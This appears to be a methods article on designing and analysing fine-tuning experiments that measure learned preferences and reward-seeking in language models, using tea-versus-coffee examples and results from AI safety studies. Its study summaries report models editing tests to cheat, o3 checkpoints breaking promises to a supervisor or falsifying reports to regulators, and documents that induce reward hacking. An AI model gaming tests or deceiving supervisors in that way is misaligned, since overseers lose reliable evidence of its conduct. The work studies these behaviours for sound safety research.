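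The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader on all four sets of tasks. Comparing opposed arms cancels a model's initial preference for comprehensions, but not its initial loyalty, because the gap measures that loyalty. The effect of the loyalty training is therefore the user-loyal model's gap minus the original model's gap. By that measure, the user-loyal model had moved toward the users on all four sets.

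Højmark and colleagues blame the user-loyal model rather than the method, partly because it learned its loyalty least well. When asked directly which authority it served, it named the users 82% of the time, while the grader-loyal and leadership-loyal models named theirs 99% and 94% of the time. But on 54 new tasks with conflicting requests, the user-loyal model followed its authority most often, 72% of the time compared with 67% and 70% for the other two. The original lean toward the grader is the better explanation.

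Training on the synthetic documents also disrupted the loyalties it was supposed to reveal. Afterward, the models followed their own authority on only 37% to 46% of the tasks with conflicting requests, though this was still about three times as often as they followed either of the other authorities.

Two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent test. Redwood had rewarded them for passing coding tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 15 points, compared with 2. These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents. They fit Redwood's separate report that the gpt-oss model took to cheating more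 strongly.

### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from an RL run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tunes, one for each combination of six authority pairs, three style choices and two opposed arms.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's gap over the users, the leadership and the EU law grew during RL, with an estimated probability above 0.999 in each case. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a test that combines coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap over the users grew was only 0.17.

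When neither authority was the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little. The forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* argues that if the documents had merely made later checkpoints more likely to follow any authority, the gap would have risen for every pair.

The formula for the gap doesn't support this argument. If a later checkpoint followed all the documents twice as strongly, p and q would both double. A large gap would double too, but a gap near zero would stay near zero. The checkpoints' written reasoning almost never mentioned anyone's taste except the grader's, so the other authorities may have had too little influence for a gap to appear between them. The flat pairs do show that RL did not greatly change how the model ranks the other three authorities relative to each other.

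The researchers next replaced coding style with honesty. In one arm, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other arm, the two changed places. In the test, the model can finish a coding task only with a certain tool, and to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. This is how often the checkpoints promised and then used it anyway:

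| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, the log-odds are ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) = −2.31, a difference of 4.2. At the early checkpoint, they are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of 0.7. In a second test, where the model could avoid a bad outcome by falsifying a report to regulators, the gap was again small early in RL and large late in RL.

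Each figure comes from a single fine-tune. When the researchers repeated another setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so runs with entirely new documents would probably vary more. A few points of noise would make little difference to the 78-point gap but could matter for the 16-point gap.

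### Both early arms fell below the untrained rate

Højmark and colleagues measured the early checkpoint before it read any documents, and it broke its promise considerably more often than the 40% and 24% recorded in the two arms. Both sets of documents therefore made the model more honest, one more than the other. Without this baseline, the difference between the arms could suggest that learning of a grader that rewards finishing makes the model break more promises.

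The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more salient to the model, regardless of who was supposed to reward them. In the notation of the tea example, this is a general effect g that lowers promise-breaking. If g is larger than what the grader documents add, both arms end up below the starting rate. Since g is the same in both arms, subtracting one from the other cancels it, and it shows up only in a comparison with the untrained baseline.

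The baseline also changes how to interpret the late result. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before training on any documents, so nearly all of the 78-point gap came from the arm trained on documents about a grader that rewards honesty. In the other arm, a general push toward honesty may have cancelled a specific push toward finishing the task, or the late checkpoint may have already behaved as though the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents added nothing new. A third arm, trained on documents that discuss honesty without mentioning who rewards it, could have helped separate these explanations by measuring g.

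### Other explanations for the growing gap

Højmark and colleagues considered several other reasons why the gap might grow during RL. The most serious is that later checkpoints' reasoning refers to the documents more often. On the ten tests they added to the original four, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned an authority's taste rose from about 1% to 11% among the longest fifth of answers. The grader's gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers that recalled the documents correctly. But on each of those ten tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several it kept none, so the answers it kept may not be typical of the rest.

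Other checks were more convincing. The gap grew among answers of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. It also grew when the researchers used percentages instead of log-odds, and when they put back the answers they had thrown out as gibberish. Gibberish is a common side effect of this training. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports it in 2% to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs, along with some loss of general ability.

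Later checkpoints might also treat it as more plausible that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a company's leadership does. On a scale of 1 to 20, the late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but this was true for all four authorities. The researchers call this weak evidence, because a model's ratings may not reflect how it learns. *Believe It or Not* found that the apparent credibility of a document's source had little effect on how well a model learned its claims, which makes this concern somewhat less serious.

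Poor recall can also distort the gap. After training on both sides of one conflict, the leadership-loyal model correctly stated the EU law's taste only 27% of the time. A copy trained on the same EU documents without the competing ones stated it correctly every time. The model could evidently learn the claim, but the competing documents interfered with it. An authority's weak influence may therefore result from the model failing to recall that authority's taste, and not only from the model giving the authority little weight.

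Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflict in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. This method correctly identified loyalties that they had planted by instruction, but on the o3 checkpoints the gap it measured did not grow during RL and often shrank. They trust fine-tuning on documents more, because a model can recognise a conflict in its prompt as a test and because they expected reward-seeking to grow. The first reason is sound, and they found examples of models reasoning this way. The second favours a method because its results agree with the hypothesis it is used to test. The disagreement between the two methods also shows that a method can detect planted loyalties and still be unreliable for comparing checkpoints.

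### Opposed arms or a neutral control

An opposed arm has two advantages over a neutral control. Its texts can match the trained arm's more closely, and the difference to be detected is about twice as large (t + c instead of t). An experimenter therefore needs only about a quarter as many answers to measure the difference with the same relative precision. However, the difference combines two learned effects, t and c, which are often unequal.

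Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained opposed arms and kept the untrained baseline. One set of documents described Anthropic's Claude models as always reward hacking when they get the chance, and the other described them as never doing so. Neither set demonstrated the behaviour. These are the results for the largest model in an internal series, called XL, and for a Haiku model:

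| Model | Measure | Untrained | "Always" documents | "Never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL | Reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents moved reward hacking in opposite directions, as intended, but by unequal amounts. The "always" documents raised it by 0.71 log-odds in XL, and the "never" documents lowered it by 0.31. The "always" set was larger, at 149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million, and included extra claims linking the pursuit of reward to hacking. Hu and colleagues found that most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, so the difference in size probably matters little. The extra claims could still matter, because they can appear from the start of training.

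Reasoning about reward rose in both arms. Some of the "never" documents described following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward, which may also have led the model to think about reward. Subtracting the "never" arm from the "always" arm would remove part of the effect of the "always" documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that both arms shared nearly all of the effect. One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the subject of the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, with the third copy in the middle. On most tests of ordinary chat, the two opposed copies scored about the same.

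Both copies trained on documents about AI scored at least as well as the copy without documents on every chat test, and considerably better on two. Comparing only the two document-trained copies with each other would suggest that the documents hardly affected chat. On one of those two tests, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored higher than the copy trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model. A fourth copy, trained on the same number of documents about something else, would show whether the subject mattered or whether any extra documents would have helped.

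The tea experiment therefore needs the untrained model and a neutral control as well as the two opposed arms. Suppose the neutral arm is trained on cheerful texts about bicycles. If it chooses tea 72% of the time, its log-odds are 0.94, almost halfway between the coffee arm's 0.41 and the tea arm's 1.52. That would favour the explanation that both sets of texts worked equally well. If the neutral arm stays at the untrained model's 65%, the tea texts probably had about four times as much effect as the coffee texts.

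## Estimating the learned preference and its uncertainty

With counterbalanced answers from every arm, the experimenter can estimate the learned preference in three steps. For each question, they average an arm's log-odds of tea over the two orders, which cancels the answer bias. They then subtract the control's average from the trained arm's average on the same question. Finally, they average these differences over all the questions:

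m(arm) = (log-odds with tea at A + log-odds with tea at B) / 2

d = m(trained) − m(control)

learned preference = average of d over the questions

Suppose that one question gives these results:

| Arm | Tea at A | Tea at B | Log-odds, tea at A | Log-odds, tea at B | Average (content) | Half the difference (answer bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73% | 27% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
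| Control | 86% | 38% | 1.82 | −0.49 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| Trained | 92% | 55% | 2.44 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 1.12 |

An experimenter who compared only against the untrained model and always listed tea as option A would report a gain of 19 percentage points, from 73% to 92%. When both orders are used, the content preference rises by 1.32 log-odds relative to the untrained model but by only 0.66 relative to the control, so half of the shift is a general effect of training.

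The trained arm chooses tea 6 percentage points more often than the control when tea is at A and 17 points more often when it is at B. In log-odds, the differences are 0.63 and 0.69, which are nearly equal because the two arms have almost the same answer bias. The gap in points is much smaller at A only because both arms are already close to 100% there.

### What the untrained model is still for

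The untrained model does not appear in the estimate. If u is its average log-odds on a question, then

(m(trained) − u) − (m(control) − u) = m(trained) − m(control)

This holds because both arms started from the same weights. Any error in measuring u also cancels if the experimenter subtracts the same measurement from both arms.

As with opposed arms, comparing each arm with the untrained model shows which one moved. The untrained model's results also show whether it began so close to 0% or 100% that a change would be hard to see.

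Running the untrained model again in each session can also reveal changes in measurement conditions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The reference was a copy trained only on correct advice. Some of the other copies ran on different server instances from the reference, and the untrained model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between instances. Kaplan therefore warns against interpreting differences of that size as effects of the harmful advice.

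If two arms start from different checkpoints, their baselines no longer cancel, and each needs its own:

learned preference = (m(trained) − u₁) − (m(control) − u₂)

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a judge model told to love an animal ranked them. The researchers trained one copy of the student toward the sequences the judge preferred (the normal arm) and another toward the ones it rejected (the swapped arm). They then repeated the procedure with each trained copy as the new student, so the two arms began the second round from different models.

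After the first round of direct preference optimization, the normal arm's probability of choosing the lion was 9.51 points above the control's, and after the second round it was 5.46 points above. If both figures use the same control, the second round lowered the preference for lions by about four points, even though the judge still favored lions. A reader who saw only the second figure would think that the second round had strengthened the preference.

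With supervised fine-tuning, the gap between the normal and swapped arms grew in the second round for all three animals, and Magistrali and colleagues conclude that repetition strengthens the transmission. For the cat, the gap grew from 1.22 to 1.92 points. The normal arm, which was trained toward the cat-lover's choices, hardly moved, going from 0.90 to 0.89 points above the control, while the swapped arm fell from 0.32 to 1.03 points below it.

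### Percentage points or log-odds

Which effect looks largest can depend on the choice of scale. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the subliminal-learning experiments with number sequences and added actors and politicians as favourites, chess moves as an alternative to numbers, and a third model, Ministral 8B. The controls learned from a neutral teacher. For one animal, a simple classifier trained to tell the trait teacher's sequences from the neutral teacher's did barely better than chance.

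The original finding held up, but the size of the effect varied. Qwen2.5-7B showed the largest effects, Gemma 3 4B showed smaller ones, and Ministral showed almost none. Numbers transmitted preferences better than chess moves did.

In the most extreme case, the Qwen control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. The difference is about 78 percentage points, or a log-odds ratio (the difference between two log-odds) of about 8.6. A model that started at 50% would have to reach 99.98% to show the same log-odds ratio.

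When a rate is near 0%, a few answers can change its log-odds a lot. Each student gave 5,000 answers, so 0.06% is three mentions of Trump. With one mention, the log-odds ratio would have been about 9.8, and with six, about 8.0. In either case, the rise would have been 78 percentage points.

Percentage points have the opposite weakness, because they make changes near 0% or 100% look small. The results of Gisler and colleagues for paraphrases of unrelated sentences show how the order of the effects depends on the scale:

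| Animal | Neutral teacher | Trait teacher | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 | 0.79 |
| Eagle | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 | 0.61 |
| Owl | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| Elephant | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 | 0.29 |
| Wolf | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 | 0.50 |

The wolf has the smallest effect in percentage points and the third largest in log-odds. An earlier version of the experiment also included a fly-loving teacher. The untrained model named the fly in 0.06% of its answers, and the neutral student, which is the control, named it in 0.3%. The control therefore rose by only about 0.2 percentage points, but by 1.6 in log-odds, which is twice the dolphin effect.

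For the tea experiment, log-odds are the better scale for the estimate because the answer bias and the starting preference cancel on that scale. The experimenter should print every arm's rates beside the estimate so that readers can see when a large ratio comes from only a few answers. If the rates are below about 1%, changing the question is better. A choice between a fly and a wasp would probably give rates closer to 50%, where both scales work.

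The experimenter also has to convert each question's rate to log-odds before averaging, because averaging the rates first can understate the shift. Suppose a model chooses tea 10% of the time on one question and 90% on another, and training adds 1 to the log-odds of both. The rates become 23% and 96%, and their average rises from 50% to 60%. The log-odds of those averages differ by only 0.39. The log-odds in the table of animals come from averaged rates, so they probably understate the shifts on individual questions.

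That order is impossible when the target is very rare. Van der Weijden and colleagues sampled each question 100 times. At a rate of 0.06%, nearly every question has no mentions and therefore no finite log-odds. The only option then is to pool the questions, so the result describes the overall rate.

### Invalid answers and refusals

Training can also change how often a model answers the question. van der Weijden and colleagues used another model to sort the students' replies into valid answers, refusals and other text. When asked for a favourite animal, the untrained Qwen and the control gave valid answers about 99% of the time, but the students of animal-loving teachers did so only about 50% of the time. Most of these students' other replies were outside the expected format, though some still revealed the model's preference.

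The study's main measure is the share of all replies that contain the animal's name, so invalid replies can wrongly raise or lower it. Suppose the control names the tiger in 20% of its replies. The trained copy names it in 30% of its valid answers, but half of its replies are invalid and never mention a tiger. Its recorded rate is then 15%, lower than the control's even though its preference is stronger. Invalid replies can also raise the rate, because a rambling reply about being a tiger would count as a choice of the tiger.

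After training on the number sequences for elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named that animal less often than the control did. Either the missing valid answers or a real loss of preference could explain this, and the overall rates can't distinguish between them.

Refusals had the opposite effect on the results for politicians. The untrained Qwen and the control refused to name a politician about 20% to 25% of the time, and the trained students refused less. Suppose a control refuses a quarter of the time and names a certain politician in 30% of its other replies, or 22.5% of all its replies. A trained copy that has the same preference but never refuses will name that politician 30% of the time. The gain of 7.5 points comes entirely from answering more often. It is far too small to explain the result for Trump, but it is larger than three of the five animal effects in the table above.

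Counting only valid answers makes the two shares add up to 100%, but it assumes that the invalid replies would have split the same way. The experimenter can check how much this assumption matters by counting every invalid reply first as one choice, then as the other. If 30% of replies choose tea, 20% choose coffee and 50% choose neither, tea has 60% of the valid answers. Tea's share would fall to 30% if every invalid reply would have been coffee, and rise to 80% if every one would have been tea. With so many invalid replies, the data don't show which drink the model prefers.

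Some of the variation in invalid replies is due to chance. In the Greek reasoning experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds with the same data and settings, although all of the reasoning was in Greek with every seed. Stability on one measure therefore doesn't show that another is stable.

The rule for matching words can also distort a rate. Nief and colleagues counted replies that contained the target word, but their wolf-trained models often named the wolverine, which doesn't contain "wolf" and so didn't count. Gisler and colleagues also matched parts of words. If they scored "fly" the same way, "butterfly" counted as a fly, and at a rate of 0.06% a few such replies would be enough to change the result.

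### What counts as a replicate

A confidence interval describes how much the estimate would vary if the experimenter repeated some part of the experiment. In the tea experiment, they could sample new answers, choose new questions, repeat the training runs or write new texts, and each gives a different interval.

Sampling more answers is the cheapest, and it soon stops helping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n questions, each with K sampled answers, into two parts:

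variance = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

A larger K reduces only the second part. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited samples would lower it only to 6.6. Reading the answer probabilities directly has the same effect as unlimited sampling. Setting the temperature to zero does not have this effect, because it makes a model that would choose tea 60% of the time choose it every time. In another of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions.

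Several answers to the same question are also not independent evidence. Gisler and colleagues took the difference between the trait and neutral arms on each of their 50 questions and computed the interval from those 50 differences. For the dolphin, the interval runs from 12.3 to 25.9 points. Treating the 10,000 answers per arm as independent would give about 17.8 to 20.4, only a fifth as wide.

The same applies to rewordings. Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each and computed intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples repeated answers and other related items in groups in the same way. In the tea experiment, the two orders of a question also belong in one group. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error three times too small.

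Magistrali and colleagues used 50 rewordings of a single question about favourite animals. After supervised fine-tuning, the normal arm gave the lion a higher probability than the control did on 98% of them (standard error 2 points). The effect was consistent across wordings but small, averaging about 2 points. The standard error treats the rewordings as 50 separate questions, so we can infer little from it about how the model would answer a different kind of question.

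Subtracting the control's score on the same question narrows the interval without requiring more data. Miller calculates that this pairing lowers the variance of the difference between two arms by a third if their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions and no sampling noise. The scores of two copies of one model are probably more strongly correlated, which would lower the variance further.

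### Training runs and training texts

Adding more questions doesn't measure how much the result would change with another training run. Wu and colleagues give two intervals for each of their ten models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average shift toward the trained belief was 14.4 points, with an interval of 10.5 to 18.5 when they resampled only the questions. The interval was more than twice as wide, from 6.7 to 24.6, when they resampled the adapters first and then the questions.

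Even the wider interval leaves out some variation. The six Qwen3-1.7B adapters share one training seed and differ in the belief they learned, so the extra width mainly reflects how much the effect varies between beliefs. With three seeds, Qwen3-8B's average shifts were 19.4, 18.9 and 19.2 points. All the adapters also learned from a single corpus, which GPT-4o wrote once, so neither interval accounts for how the results might vary with newly written replies.

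In subliminal learning, the choice of data can affect the student's preferences more than the training seed does. Nief and colleagues varied the seed for generating the teacher's numbers separately from the seed for training the student, and found that most of the variance in Qwen's preferences came from the data seed. They therefore generated six datasets for most of their experiments.

van der Weijden and colleagues did the reverse. They generated one dataset for each favourite and trained five students on it with different seeds, so their intervals leave out what is probably the larger source of variation. An interval that excludes zero in their study shows that those particular 10,000 sequences shift the model reliably. Whether a new set from the same teacher would do so is less certain.

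Repeated training runs on one dataset can understate the uncertainty. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effect varies with a standard deviation of 8 points between datasets and 3 points between training runs on the same dataset. The spread among five runs on one dataset gives a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points, but the correct standard error for a claim about such datasets in general is √(8² + 3²/5), or 8.1 points. Training once on each of five datasets takes the same amount of training and lowers the standard error to √((8² + 3²)/5), or 3.8 points.

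Training before the arms separate raises the same problem. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of the last training stage in runs that all started from one checkpoint, and it notes that the resulting spread does not cover the whole procedure. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three seeds with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 points over four seeds with another method. The control's spread may therefore be a poor estimate of the trained arm's, so both arms need repeated runs.

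In the tea experiment, suppose the average difference of 0.66 comes from 100 questions, and the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√100 = 0.08, and the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.82. The experimenter then writes five new sets of tea texts and control texts, trains a pair of copies on each set, and gets estimates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is also 0.66, but the standard error across pairs is 0.13. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval becomes 0.30 to 1.02. A claim about texts that praise tea needs this second interval, because the first supports only a claim about one pair of fine-tuned copies.

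### Comparing changes between arms

Testing whether the texts had an effect requires comparing the trained arm with the control directly. Researchers sometimes test each arm against the untrained model instead, and infer an effect because only the trained arm changed significantly. Suppose the trained arm's preference for tea rises by 0.30 and the control's by 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.13. The first change is significant at the 5% level (0.30/0.13 = 2.3) and the second is not (0.20/0.13 = 1.5). But if the errors are independent, the difference of 0.10 between the arms has a standard error of √(0.13² + 0.13²), or 0.18, so chance could easily produce it.

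Gisler and colleagues found a significant effect for the wolf-loving teacher, at 2.1 points (interval 0.3 to 4.0), but not for the owl-loving teacher, at 3.6 points (interval −1.1 to 8.2). This does not show that a preference for wolves is easier to transmit, because the estimate for owls is larger. If the two errors are independent, the estimated difference (owl minus wolf) is 1.5 points, with an interval of about −3.5 to 6.5.

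*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) made the comparison correctly. It tested whether an intervention helped groups of language models recover in two configurations, one with GPT-4o mini and one with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The log odds ratio was 1.06 in the first (standard error 0.215) and −0.06 in the second (0.205). The difference divided by its standard error is

z = (1.06 + 0.06) / √(0.215² + 0.205²) ≈ 3.8

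so the configurations did respond differently. They also had different recovery rates to begin with, 43.9% and 27.1%, and the paper notes that the test can't show why the responses differ.

The estimator for the tea experiment avoids this mistake, because it subtracts the control before testing anything.

### What a null result needs

If the interval for the learned preference includes zero, the texts may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (2010) criticises a well-known study of happiness for confusing these two possibilities. That study reported that spouses who live apart have no significant effect on each other's happiness. The estimate was 2%, with an interval from −18% to 31%. This interval contained the whole interval for spouses who live together.

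Kaplan reports two numbers that make a null result informative. One is the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The other is an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. In the tea example with five pairs of copies, the smallest detectable preference would be somewhat more than 2.8 × 0.13 = 0.36 log-odds because there are so few pairs.

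The smallest change a test can detect, in percentage points, depends on the model's starting rate. Kaplan measured how often models turned down chances to expand their own resources or role. Qwen3.5-9B turned them down about 95% of the time when it could reason first, and the smallest detectable change was 3.2 points. Without reasoning, it turned them down about 85% of the time, and the smallest detectable change was 6.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B turned them down about 63% of the time, and the smallest detectable change was 10.8 points. In log-odds, these changes are 0.53, 0.44 and 0.44, so the test was about equally sensitive in all three cases. Most of the apparent difference comes from the percentage scale.

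Before looking at the results, an experimenter has to decide how large an effect would matter. Wu and colleagues used a margin of 5 points. When they trained and scored Llama-3.1-8B at lower numerical precision, the shift toward the trained belief changed by −1.1 points, with a 90% interval of −2.8 to 0.6. The whole interval lies within the margin, so they can say the lower precision made no important difference.

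When a rate is near 0%, a margin in percentage points is too easy to satisfy. The fly-loving teacher's effect was 0.1 points, with an interval of −0.2 to 0.3. The neutral student named the fly in only 0.3% of its answers, so even this narrow interval includes both a doubling of that rate and a fall of two thirds.

A precise null result can also disappear under different test conditions. After training on medical advice that was 75% harmful, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on scored 1.2 points below the copy trained on correct advice (interval −3.2 to 1.4). With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model scored 30.4 points below that copy.
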